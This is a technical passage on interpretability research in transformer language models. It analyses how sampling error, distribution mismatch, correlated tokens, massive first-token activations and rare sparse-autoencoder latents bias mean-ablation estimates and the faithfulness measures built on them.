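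### Mean ablation as a stand-in for resampling

Some interpretability researchers doubt that anyone should want mean ablation for its own sake. In their view, the quantity of interest is how the model behaves on average when the component's activation comes from a typical other input:

E[f(x, a(X′))], averaged over X′.

Mean ablation instead computes f(x, E[a(X′)]), moving the average inside the function to save computation. The squaring example shows how this can go wrong when the function is curved. On this view, a single resampled activation is also an approximation, but a noisier one.

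Mean ablation takes one run per prompt, the same as resampling once per prompt. It takes less computation than the full average, which needs many runs per prompt. But an experimenter who wants the average effect over all m evaluation inputs doesn't need the full average for each one, because one fresh draw per prompt gives the right answer on average, with some extra noise that shrinks as m grows. The mean therefore saves computation only for someone who wants a reliable number for an individual prompt, as McGrath and colleagues did.

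Their other reply is that resampling has its own bias, because it pushes the model towards the other input's answer. On IOI, a head that carries the name "Mary" may carry "Gary" after resampling, which pushes the model towards answering "Gary" in a way that merely removing the name would not. Averaging over many draws doesn't remove this bias, because the model received false information in every draw. Li and Janson make the same objection in their theory, where they call the effect spoofing, and in their data resampling did nearly twice as much damage as the mean.

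The defenders also hold that the choice of ablation determines what is being tested, so no baseline is right for every purpose. Zero ablation is suitable for finding which parts one would need to rebuild a behaviour from nothing, including the constants. Mean ablation takes whatever is constant across the reference distribution as given and tests the effect of the rest. Resampling tests whether the component's value on one input can replace its value on another. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without the component's information. In the squaring network, these tests give different but correct results, because the output needs a non-zero value from the component but doesn't depend on which one.

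Even with a clear question, an experimenter can choose a baseline that gives a poor answer. For example, experimenters can use zero, mean or resample ablation to estimate how much information about the input a component supplies, but on IOI the results differ by factors of two or three.

The difference between mean ablation and resample ablation is also smaller in practice than the dispute implies, because the mean is estimated from a finite sample. With only one reference input, μ̂ = a(x₁), and mean ablation is the same as resample ablation with one draw reused for every prompt. The original IOI study used about seven prompts for each mean, so its method fell between resampling and ablation with the true mean.

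## Where error in the estimated mean comes from

An estimated mean can be wrong for two reasons. The reference sample may be small, so that μ̂ partly reflects the particular inputs in it, as with the seven or so prompts behind each mean in the original IOI study. Or the inputs may come from the wrong distribution. If μ is the mean that the experimenter wants, and μ′ is the mean of the distribution that the inputs actually come from, then

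μ̂ − μ = (μ̂ − μ′) + (μ′ − μ).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second does not depend on the sample. For example, someone who studies a model on Python code but averages its activations over web pages gets a mean that lacks the constant signal that the text is Python. Ablation then removes that signal along with everything else, no matter how many web pages are averaged.

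### How fast the sampling error shrinks

Suppose first that the distribution is right and the n reference inputs are independent. The error is then an average of n deviations:

μ̂ − μ = (1/n) [ (a(x₁) − μ) + … + (a(xₙ) − μ) ].

Each deviation is zero on average, so μ̂ is right on average. To get the covariance of the error, multiply this vector by its own transpose and take the expected value. That gives n² products, one for every pair of inputs. A product of deviations from two different inputs averages to zero, because the inputs are independent. The n products of a deviation with itself remain, and each averages to Σ. With the factor 1/n² in front,

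Cov(μ̂) = nΣ/n² = Σ/n.

The expected squared length of the error is the sum of the diagonal entries of this matrix:

E‖μ̂ − μ‖² = tr(Σ)/n.

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates. If each had a variance of 1, tr(Σ) would be 768, and a single activation would typically lie √768, or about 27.7, from the mean. The table gives the typical length of the error (the square root of its expected squared length) for several sample sizes.

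| Reference inputs | Typical length of the error | As a share of the activation's own spread |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3% |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

The shares in the last column are 1/√n, so they do not depend on the number of coordinates or their variances. They also hold along any unit vector u, where the activation has variance uᵀΣu and the error has variance uᵀΣu/n. The error's variance is therefore largest in the directions where the activation varies most between inputs, which are also the directions most likely to carry the information that ablation is supposed to remove. If a head's output varies mainly with the name in the prompt, the error in its mean is mainly leftover information about the names in the sampled prompts.

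### When more data stops helping

With inputs from the wrong distribution, which has covariance Σ′, the expected squared error is

E‖μ̂ − μ‖² = tr(Σ′)/n + ‖μ′ − μ‖².

The cross term is zero because the sampling error averages to zero. If μ′ lies a distance of 1 from μ in the same 768 coordinates, the typical error with seven inputs is 10.5, nearly all of it from sampling. With 768 inputs the two terms are equal. With 20,000 inputs the typical error is 1.02, and more data cannot reduce it below 1.

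An experimenter can't detect the second term from the reference sample, because a fresh sample from the same source would give nearly the same μ̂. That agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the estimate is accurate. To find the mismatch, the experimenter has to consider which properties the reference inputs share with the task inputs. McGrath and colleagues consider the choice of distribution an advantage of resampling, since it can control for input properties that would otherwise confound the result. Choosing the distribution used to estimate the mean can do the same.

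A mismatch can also be harmless. On IOI, Li and Janson averaged over either task prompts or altered prompts, and in both cases the optimal loss gap for the median component was about a third of the mean-ablation gap. But the median could hide a large difference in the few heads that detect repeated names.

### The estimated mean is too long

Although each coordinate of μ̂ is right on average, its length is not. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but their squares don't, so

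E‖μ̂‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n.

If the true mean in the 768-coordinate example has length 10, an estimate from seven inputs has a typical length of 14.5, and an estimate from 100 inputs has a typical length of 10.4.

This can matter because transformers normalise the residual stream before most of their computations. The usual method is LayerNorm, for which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula

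LN(x) = ((x − m)/s) ⊙ γ + β.

Here m is the average of the vector's coordinates, s is their standard deviation (with a small constant added for stability), and γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. A longer vector has a larger s, so lengthening one contribution to the residual stream makes all the others smaller after normalisation. Suppose the stream would have length 30 with the true mean. An error of length 10.5 at right angles to the stream increases its length to 31.8, and the normalisation then scales down everything else in the stream by about 6%.

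The real activation is longer still, because its expected squared length is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ), which gives a typical length of 29.5 in the example. Ablation with the true mean therefore tends to leave the residual stream shorter than usual. Sampling error restores some of the missing length, but the added content comes from unrelated inputs.

### Splitting the sample

In these formulas, n is the number of independent inputs used to estimate one particular mean. It can be far smaller than the number of inputs or tokens the experimenter ran.

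One source of error is estimating a separate mean for each group of prompts. If 105 prompts come from 15 templates, each template's mean is estimated from only seven prompts. Splitting the prompts this way reduces the squared sampling error only if the variance within a template is less than one-fifteenth of the overall variance. Otherwise, it increases sampling error in exchange for a mean that fits the template better. The pooled mean is then less noisy, but it comes from the wrong distribution for estimating one template's mean.

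Dividing prompts into narrow groups leaves few prompts for estimating each group's mean. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) divided their prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, so that activations within a group would vary with the prompt and not with the answer or the positions. Their evaluation set had 1,755 prompts, but no group had more than eleven. A mean over eleven prompts would be off by about 30% of the activation's spread.

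When prompts differ in length, computing a separate mean for each position leaves fewer samples for later positions. Suppose 100 reference prompts range in length from 11 to 30 tokens, with five prompts of each length. All 100 contribute to the mean at token 11 but only five to the mean at token 30, so the error at token 30 is about 4.5 times as large, if the activation varies equally at both positions.

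### Tokens from the same document

Each document supplies hundreds of activations to a mean over all positions, but these are correlated because tokens from one document share a subject, a language and a style. The estimated mean therefore has more error than it would with the same number of independent activations.

Take one coordinate with variance σ², documents of L tokens, and a correlation of ρ between any two tokens of the same document. The sum over a document has L variance terms of σ² and L(L − 1) covariance terms of ρσ², so the variance of the document's average is

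(σ²/L) (1 + (L − 1)ρ).

Without the correlation it would be σ²/L. With N tokens in total, from independent documents, the variance of the mean is therefore the same as for a smaller number of independent tokens:

effective size = N / (1 + (L − 1)ρ).

For 100 documents of 512 tokens and ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 26.55. The 51,200 tokens are therefore equivalent to about 1,930 independent tokens, and the error is about five times as large as it would be if all 51,200 were independent. Even a weak correlation has a large effect because each token is correlated with the 511 others in its document.

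Using longer documents hardly improves the estimated mean. As L grows, each document's contribution approaches 1/ρ, which is 20 independent tokens here, so 100 documents count as at most 2,000 independent tokens. Using more, shorter documents gives a more accurate estimate from the same number of tokens. If the 51,200 tokens came from 800 documents of 64 tokens each, they would count as about 12,300 independent tokens.

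Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which adjust the confidence of the model's predictions. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. If ρ were again 0.05, those 512,000 tokens would be equivalent to about 19,300 independent tokens. The error in the mean would then be about 0.7% of the neuron's spread, which is still small.

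The ρ in the formula is best read as an average over pairs of tokens, because neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones. ρ also differs between directions, so the same μ̂ can be accurate in one direction and poor in another. A direction that encodes the language of the text barely changes within a document, so its ρ is close to 1 and 100 documents count as little more than 100 independent observations. A direction that responds to commas may have a ρ near zero.

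### Massive activations and the first token

All of this assumes that no single token dominates the average, but in many language models one does. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates in the residual stream take very large values at a few tokens. They call a value massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. The largest was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, against a median of 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, against a median of 0.3.

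These values occur in fixed coordinates and usually at the first token, although some models also have them at punctuation or at words such as "and" and "of". Later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that have them. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern for the first token in 2023, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The values change little from text to text and act like a bias. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the same four values to their means over 100 sequences, accuracy was 68.94%.

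Those means were specific to the tokens concerned. A mean over all positions is a different matter, and LLaMA2-13B gives the simplest case, because only its first token has massive activations. One coordinate there averages −1,277.5, while the median magnitude in the layer is 0.4. Let m₁ be the average of a coordinate at the first token and m₂ its average at the other L − 1 tokens. The pooled mean is

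m₁/L + (1 − 1/L) m₂,

so including the first token shifts it by (m₁ − m₂)/L, or about −1,277.5/L. With texts of 4,096 tokens the shift is −0.3, which is within the ordinary range. With 512 tokens it is −2.5. With prompts of 20 tokens, a typical length in circuit studies, it is −64, or 160 times the median magnitude. No token in the model has a value like that. The first token's is twenty times as large, and the others' are close to zero.

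This shift comes from the length of the reference texts, not from sampling error. Every text has exactly one first token, so collecting more 20-token prompts only makes the estimate of −64 more precise. An experimenter who averages over short texts will get a different mean from one who averages over long texts, even with the same model. Sampling error becomes a problem if the experimenter draws tokens at random instead of using whole texts. A random sample of 10,000 tokens from 512-token texts would contain about 20 first tokens, give or take four or five, so the mean of this coordinate would have a standard error of about 0.56, roughly a hundred times that of an ordinary coordinate.

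GPT-2, the model behind most of the IOI results, also has massive activations at the first token only. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times that at other positions. In a 20-token prompt, this token would add a vector of length 180 to the pooled mean. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the first token's vector in GPT-2 small is more than ten times as long as the others, except in the early layers and the last layer. The size of the shift in the mean therefore also depends on the layer.

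The components that write the massive values are the most directly affected. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these values mainly to the MLP of one layer, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of that MLP's input controls whether they appear. Replacing this MLP's output with a pooled mean removes most of the massive value from the first token and gives every other token a false one. A later normalisation layer would then shrink the ordinary coordinates of those other tokens.

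Using a separate mean for the first position avoids the shift, and the sampling error of that mean can be zero. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) points out that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models usually put the same beginning-of-sequence marker before every text, so the first activation is the same on all inputs and can be measured from one input. Qwen-2.5-3B adds no marker, so its first activation varies with the first token of the text.

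Without a fixed marker, even a small relative error in the largest activations is large in absolute terms. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, so its mean over 100 sequences has a standard error of 14. This is only 0.6% of the value but 70 times the median activation magnitude. The length of the error vector then mostly reflects two coordinates and is a poor summary of the error in the rest. The two largest coordinates have variances of about 19,900 and 6,900. If the other 4,094 have standard deviations of around 0.5, like the ordinary activations that Sun and colleagues measured, they add only about 1,000 to tr(Σ), and the two largest account for about 96% of the expected squared error.

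Researchers who average activations in these models often treat the first token separately. Guo and colleagues leave it out of their ablations. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) uses 16 prompts to estimate the typical spread of the residual stream, with one average for first tokens and another for the rest. The first average uses only 16 values, but they probably vary little. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) takes separate means of massive activations at first and later tokens because the two differ so much in scale.

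Dropping the first token is not always enough. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the marker when the marker is present, and at the first full stop rather than the first token when it is absent. Sun and colleagues had listed Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at both the first token and punctuation, so the location may vary with the text. Owen and colleagues found that the marker also matters considerably in the Gemma models, though how much varies with model size and generation. Activations from a reference sample with the marker and an evaluation sample without it therefore come from different distributions, even if the text is identical.

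### Latents that rarely fire

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are zero on most inputs, and this also makes their means hard to estimate. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of inputs, and that when it fires its value has mean c and standard deviation c/2. Its overall mean is pc. The expected square is p(c² + c²/4) = 1.25pc², so the variance is 1.25pc² − p²c². Dividing the standard error by the mean gives

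relative error = √( (1.25/p − 1) / n ).

For p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the relative error is √0.125, or about 35%. Most of this error comes from variation in how many inputs the latent fires on. It fires on about ten of the 10,000, and that count has a standard deviation of about 3.2, or 32%. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 125,000 inputs.

The latent may not fire at all in a small reference sample. With 100 inputs, the chance of this is about 90%. If it happens, the estimated mean is exactly zero and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Correlated tokens make the estimate worse. A latent that responds to a rare subject might fire ten times in one document and never in the others, so the ten firings provide little more information about the mean than one would.

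Yet the error is often too small to matter. If the latent averages 10 when it fires, its true mean is 0.01, and a 35% error is 0.0035. Replacing a value of 10 with 0.0135 instead of 0.01 makes almost no difference to the activation. The massive coordinate in LLaMA2-13B had a smaller relative error, about 23% over 10,000 random tokens, but its absolute error was 0.56, larger than the typical size of the other coordinates.

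## How the error passes into the measured effect

How much an error in μ̂ changes the measured effect depends on how strongly the output responds to the replacement value. The experimenter wants G(μ), the average output with the activation set to its true mean μ, but measures G(μ̂). If the estimation error is δ = μ̂ − μ, the error in the measured effect is G(μ + δ) − G(μ), plus the usual noise from having finitely many evaluation inputs.

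### Noise and bias

If G is smooth and δ is small, a second-order expansion around μ gives

G(μ̂) ≈ G(μ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of G at μ, with one slope for each coordinate of the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature.

The linear term gᵀδ is zero on average because δ is. It moves the result up for some reference samples and down for others, and since δ has covariance Σ/n,

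variance ≈ gᵀΣg / n.

The quadratic term does not average to zero. It equals half the trace of Hδδᵀ, and δδᵀ averages to Σ/n, so

E[G(μ̂)] − G(μ) ≈ tr(HΣ) / (2n).

This is the plug-in bias, the systematic error that arises from putting an estimated mean into a curved function.

For example, if a neuron's activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, and G(v) = 0.1(v − 1.5)², then the true value is G(2) = 0.025. At the mean, the slope of G is 0.1 and its curvature is 0.2, so the bias is 0.2 × 9 / (2n) = 0.9/n and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1 × 3/√n = 0.3/√n.

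| Reference inputs | Expected measured value | Bias | Noise (leading term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

With seven inputs, the measured value is on average six times the true one. The bias column is exact because G is quadratic, but the noise column leaves out the variation in δ², which matters in small samples. If the activation is normally distributed, the full standard deviation at n = 7 is 0.21, not 0.11.

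Bias shrinks like 1/n and noise like 1/√n, so bias is larger than noise in small samples, up to n = tr(HΣ)² / (4gᵀΣg), which is 9 here. Bias is also larger near a minimum or maximum of G, where the slope is close to zero, while noise is larger where G is nearly straight.

The crossover can take many more inputs when the activation vector is long, because the noise depends only on the variance along g, while the bias adds up over every curved direction. Suppose 768 coordinates each have variance 1 and curvature 0.01, and the gradient g has length 0.1. The bias is then 3.84/n and the noise is 0.1/√n, so the bias is larger up to about 1,475 inputs. At n = 100, the bias is nearly four times the noise.

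### Between resampling and the true mean

Since mean ablation with n = 1 is resample ablation, the first row of the table gives the expected result of resampling, 0.925, and larger samples move the result from there towards the true-mean value of 0.025. Because the bias is proportional to 1/n, the position in between has a simple form:

E[G(μ̂)] ≈ (1 − 1/n) G(μ) + (1/n) E[G(a(X′))].

A mean over seven inputs is thus one-seventh of the way from mean ablation to resample ablation. Running the model once with this mean gives a different result from resampling seven times and averaging the outputs. In the example, seven resampled runs still average 0.925 in expectation, whereas one run with the mean of the same seven activations averages 0.154.

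On IOI, Li and Janson measured average loss gaps of 0.0405 under mean ablation and 0.0559 under resampling, which give a rough idea of the bias. If we treat 0.0405 as the gap under the true mean, the formula predicts a gap of 0.0405 + (0.0559 − 0.0405)/7 = 0.0427 for a mean estimated from seven prompts, about 5% too high. That bias is small, but the prediction assumes that G is roughly quadratic as far as the resampled activations, and an average over 156 components could hide a large bias in a few.

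For a convex G (one that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl), a larger reference sample never makes the expected loss worse. The proof needs only the averages that leave out one input. Let μ̂₋ᵢ be the mean of the n − 1 inputs other than xᵢ. Each input is missing from exactly one of these n averages, so their own average is the full mean:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ.

By convexity, the value of G at an average is at most the average of its values, so

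G(μ̂) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ G(μ̂₋ᵢ).

If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, every μ̂₋ᵢ has the same distribution as a mean over n − 1 inputs. Taking expectations of both sides then shows that the expected loss with n inputs is at most the expected loss with n − 1. By the same inequality, the expected loss is never below G(μ), although the loss measured with a particular sample can be. In the example, the measured loss is zero if μ̂ is 1.5.

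Convexity is easy to guarantee only in simple cases. KL divergence from the intact prediction is convex in the ablated model's logits, so G is convex if those logits are linear in the replacement value. McGrath and colleagues show that a layer's direct contribution to the logits is linear if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. Most components also affect the logits through later layers, which recompute their outputs after the ablation, so G may not be convex.

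The squaring network, with its loss of (v² − 1)², is a counterexample. With one reference input, v is ±1 and the loss is 0. With two, the mean is 0 half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5. The expected loss approaches 1 as n grows, so a more accurate mean raises it. On IOI, however, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to estimate the mean, the direction expected in the convex case.

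### One error shared by every evaluation input

Averaging over more evaluation inputs removes the differences between them, but they all share the same δ, so its effect stays.

Suppose that the reference and evaluation samples are separate. For a fixed μ̂, the measured effect varies around its expected value with variance V/m, where V is the variance of the per-input effect. That expected value itself changes from one reference sample to another, with variance gᵀΣg/n to first order. The total is

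Var(Δ̂) ≈ V/m + gᵀΣg/n.

The usual standard error, the spread of the per-input effects divided by √m, includes only the first term. With V = 4, gᵀΣg = 1, m = 10,000 and n = 7, it is √0.0004 = 0.02. The correct standard error is √(0.0004 + 0.1429) = 0.38, about nineteen times as large. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval of two usual standard errors on either side of the estimate would contain the true effect only about 8% of the time. Raising m to a million would leave the correct standard error at 0.38. The reference sample would need 2,500 inputs for the two terms to be equal at m = 10,000.

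Repeating the evaluation on new inputs with the stored mean does not reveal this error. The repeats agree to within about 0.03 because they all share it.

Sharing μ̂ between measurements can also make comparisons more accurate. If an experimenter ablates one component on two tasks with the same μ̂, the error in the difference between the two effects is (g₁ − g₂)ᵀδ, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients on the two tasks. If the two tasks depend on the component in similar ways, their gradients are similar and most of the error cancels, so the difference may be reliable even when neither effect is reliable on its own.

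Resampling with a fresh draw for every evaluation prompt has no error shared across prompts. In the running example, the measured effect would converge to 0.925, rather than 0.025, as data is added.

### Using one sample for both purposes

Computing the mean on the evaluation inputs is convenient because the experimenter has already run the intact model on them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* may well do this, since it uses a single symbol for the dataset used to compute the means and the dataset used to compute the metric. Reusing the sample changes both the noise and the bias in the measured effect.

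Take the noise first. If the output is linear in the activation, f(x, v) = cᵀv + b(x), the measured effect is c times the difference between μ̂ and the average activation on the evaluation inputs. With one sample for both, this difference is exactly zero, so the two errors cancel completely. For other functions they cancel in part. To first order, the variance with a shared sample of n inputs is

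(V + gᵀΣg + 2K) / n,

where K is the covariance, across inputs, between the ablation effect on x and gᵀ(a(x) − μ). K tends to be negative, because on an input whose activation pushes the metric up, removing that activation brings the metric down. With V = 4, gᵀΣg = 1 and 100 inputs, the standard error can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on K. Two separate samples of 100 would give 0.22.

The bias comes from a leak. The mean contains each input's own activation with weight 1/n:

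μ̂ = (1/n) a(xⱼ) + (1 − 1/n) μ̂₋ⱼ.

The replacement on xⱼ therefore carries some information about xⱼ, and in the terms of Li and Janson the ablation is no longer total. Let g(x) be the slope of f(x, v) at v = μ for one particular input. The linear part of the error, averaged over the sample, is a double sum of the products g(xⱼ)ᵀ(a(xᵢ) − μ), divided by n². Products of two different inputs average to zero, and the n products of an input with itself remain, so the extra bias is

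(1/n) E[ g(x)ᵀ(a(x) − μ) ].

If v has the same effect for every input, g(x) is constant and the extra bias is zero. But a loss measured against the intact model's predictions usually falls as the replacement moves towards the real activation, which makes the extra bias negative.

In the running example, suppose the loss on input x is 0.1(v − a(x) + 0.5)², so that the best replacement differs from input to input. The average loss is G(v) plus a constant of 0.9, so the plug-in bias is still 0.9/n. Using separate samples to estimate the mean and measure the loss overstates the loss by 0.9/n on average. Reusing one sample for both adds the leak of −0.2 × 9/n = −1.8/n, so it understates the loss by 0.9/n on average. At n = 7, these errors are +0.129 and −0.129. A variance computed around the sample's own mean is too low for the same reason, which is why statisticians divide by n − 1 instead of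 n.

Error in the estimated mean distorts the measured effect most when groups are small. A covariance computed from three prompts and their own means is a third too small on average, and averaging over many such groups does not remove this bias. In a simulation with 60 groups of three prompts, Guo and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 35% of the time around these plug-in estimates and 96% of the time around estimates corrected for the bias.

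### A mean term and a covariance

The expansion so far was around the mean, but in October 2026 Guo and colleagues published an identity that starts from the real activation and splits a mean-ablation effect into its components. They needed a formula for the first-order effect of an intervention because they were asking whether the features that correlate with a behaviour are also the ones that change it when ablated.

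Let γ(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at its real value a(x), which one backward pass gives for each prompt. Ablation changes the activation by μ̂ − a(x), so the first-order effect is the average of (μ̂ − a(x))ᵀγ(x). Split the activation into its mean and a deviation, do the same for the gradient, and multiply out. Each product of a mean with a deviation averages to zero, which leaves

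first-order effect = (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ E[γ(x)] − tr Cov(a(x), γ(x)),

with μ as the mean over the evaluation distribution. The first part is a mean term, the average change in the activation times the average gradient. The second is a covariance between the activation and the gradient, and it doesn't depend on the replacement value, because a constant has no covariance with anything. Zero ablation has the same covariance, with −μᵀE[γ(x)] as its mean term.

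With the true mean, the mean term vanishes and only the covariance remains. An estimation error δ brings the mean term back as δᵀE[γ(x)].

In the running example, if all inputs respond alike, the gradient is 0.2(a(x) − 1.5). Its average is 0.1 and its covariance with the activation is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the first-order effect of mean ablation is −1.8 + 0.1δ. The actual effect with the true mean is 0.025 − 0.925 = −0.9, half as large, because the gradient shrinks as the activation moves toward the mean. The identity overstates the covariance term here, but it gives the right sensitivity to δ.

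If everything downstream is linear and responds the same way on all inputs, the gradient is the same vector c everywhere and the covariance is zero. The true average effect of mean ablation is then zero, because the increases and decreases on individual inputs cancel, however large they are. The measured effect is cᵀδ plus evaluation noise, so it is entirely error. If cᵀa(x) has a standard deviation of 3, estimating the mean from seven inputs typically gives a measured effect of about 1.1. With 10,000 evaluation inputs the usual standard error is 0.03, so this result would look highly significant.

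The IOI task avoids this because its metric changes from prompt to prompt. The gradient of the logit difference points towards "Mary" on prompts where Mary is the answer and towards "John" where John is. The activation of a head that copies the correct name varies with this gradient, and the covariance captures that. The average gradient should be close to zero along the direct path to the logits, since any name is as likely to be right as wrong. Names left over in μ̂ then raise the logit difference on some prompts and lower it on others, so the shared error nearly cancels. This argument covers only first-order effects on the direct path. It doesn't address the plug-in bias, and it would fail on a task where the same answer is always correct.

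For a single neuron, the identity also says how large a reference sample has to be. A typical δ is the activation's standard deviation divided by √n, so the ratio of the covariance to the spurious mean term is about

√n × |correlation of a(x) and γ(x)| × (standard deviation of γ(x) / |average of γ(x)|).

The activation's scale cancels when the two terms are compared. If the correlation is 0.1 and the gradient's standard deviation equals the magnitude of its mean, the two terms are equal at n = 100, and the covariance is ten times the other term at n = 10,000.

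#### What Guo and colleagues measured

Guo and colleagues computed both terms for sparse autoencoder latents in four language models, on ten of their eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and IOI. They took each latent's mean over one set of prompts and measured effects on a second set, from which they removed ten prompts that also occurred in the first. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The table covers mean ablation and has one estimate for each latent on each task.

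| Model | Estimates | Covariance larger than mean term | Covariance reverses the sign of the mean term | Median share of covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 52% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 229 | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 456 | 39% | 19% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 22% | 13% | 28% |

The last column gives the covariance as a share of the two terms' combined size. The share would have been 100% throughout if each reference mean had matched the mean of the inputs it was applied to. In three of the four models, the mean term was larger than the covariance more than half the time.

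Sampling error is probably not the main reason. The reference means were averaged over a whole task, using between 71 and 1,605 prompts, while the two terms came from groups of prompts with the same answer and length. A latent that responds to French has a different mean on prompts whose answer is "French" than on all language prompts. This difference enters the mean term even if both means are exact, so some of the table's mean term is real covariance between groups. The table is better evidence that the choice of population matters than that the samples were too small.

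Two other results are reasons for caution about the percentages. After correcting for multiple tests, Guo and colleagues could distinguish the covariance from zero in 24 of 46 cases on GPT-2, but in only 27 of 227 and 58 of 447 on the two Gemma models. These counts come from zero ablation, which has the same covariance as mean ablation. The results also depend heavily on how the latents are chosen. Under zero ablation, the covariance exceeded the mean term in 34% and 39% of cases on the Gemma models, but in only 3–4% when they chose latents by the size of a regression coefficient.

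For single latents under zero ablation, the first-order formula predicted the correct sign of the effect on individual prompts in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect. Leaving out the covariance made the predictions worse in all four models, and on GPT-2 it raised the average error from 0.026 to 0.054 standard deviations.

### Several components at once

A faithfulness test can ablate over a hundred components at once. The formulas still hold if μ̂ stands for all the means in one long vector and Σ for the joint covariance of all the activations. Because one set of runs supplies all the means, the errors of different components are correlated, and the variance includes their covariances:

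gᵀΣg/n = (1/n) [ Σₖ gₖᵀΣₖₖgₖ + 2 Σₖ﹤ₗ gₖᵀΣₖₗgₗ ].

Suppose an experimenter ablates the 118 heads of GPT-2 small that are outside the IOI circuit, and each contributes equally to the noise. If their errors were independent, the total noise would be √118 times that of one head, or about 11 times. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the total would be about 39 times that of one head. Positive correlations are likely where many heads respond to the same properties of a prompt, though heads with opposing effects would cancel some of the noise.

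The plug-in bias gains similar cross terms. These can appear even if no component has any bias when ablated alone, so single-component tests can't detect them. Let the output be the product of two activations, a₁a₂. With only the first ablated, the output is v₁a₂(x), which is linear in v₁ and has no plug-in bias. With both ablated, the output is μ̂₁μ̂₂, whose expected value is μ₁μ₂ + Cov(a₁, a₂)/n. The covariance term arises because both means are estimated from the same inputs, so their errors are correlated when the activations are.

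Guo and colleagues tested sets of latents in four models and found that such interactions accounted for most of what the first-order formula missed only in Gemma-2-9B. In all four models, the part the formula missed shrank roughly with the square of the scale as they scaled the interventions down, as a second-order expansion predicts.

Ablating many components also changes the gradient. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in the middle of their 7-billion-parameter model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later layers could offset part of an error in μ̂ in the same way. In a circuit test, most of the layers that might compensate are fixed at their means, so the output may be more sensitive to each error than single-component results suggest.

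The final score can dampen or amplify these errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines faithfulness as

F = (A − B) / (T − B),

where A is the circuit's average score, B is the score with the whole model ablated, and T is the intact model's score. An error in A changes F by that error divided by T − B. An error in B has a weight only 1 − F times as large, with the opposite sign. With the IOI figures of T = 3.56 and A = 3.1, and assuming B = 0, an error of 0.2 in A moves faithfulness from 87% to 93%, while the same error in B lowers it by less than one point. B matters much more for a circuit with low faithfulness.

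### Zero and the optimal constant

Zero ablation has no estimation error, so its variance is V/m and the usual standard error is correct. In the running example, it gives G(0) = 0.225 because it doesn't depend on a reference sample. If the goal is to measure the true-mean value of 0.025, zero ablation is off by 0.2, and a mean estimated from five or more inputs gives a closer result on average.

A small error in the optimal constant has no first-order effect on G, because the optimal constant lies at the minimum of G, where the gradient is zero. In the example, the optimum is 1.5 and the mean is 2. Replacing 1.5 with 1.6 raises the loss by 0.001, whereas replacing 2 with 2.1 raises it by 0.011.

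However, the constant that Li and Janson fit has its own estimation error, because they fit it on a finite set of inputs. Suppose that the fit uses N inputs. Let H now be the curvature of G at the optimum, and let S be the covariance across inputs of the slope of f(x, v) there. The fitted constant is the point where the average slope over the sample is zero, which puts it at a distance from the optimum of about H⁻¹ times the sampling error in the average slope. Its covariance is then H⁻¹SH⁻¹/N, and putting this into the quadratic term gives an expected excess loss on new inputs of

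tr(H⁻¹S) / (2N).

On the inputs used for fitting, the loss is too low by the same amount. With the input-dependent loss from the running example, the excess is 0.9/N, the same as the plug-in bias of the mean. In that case, fitting the constant does not reduce sampling error compared with averaging.

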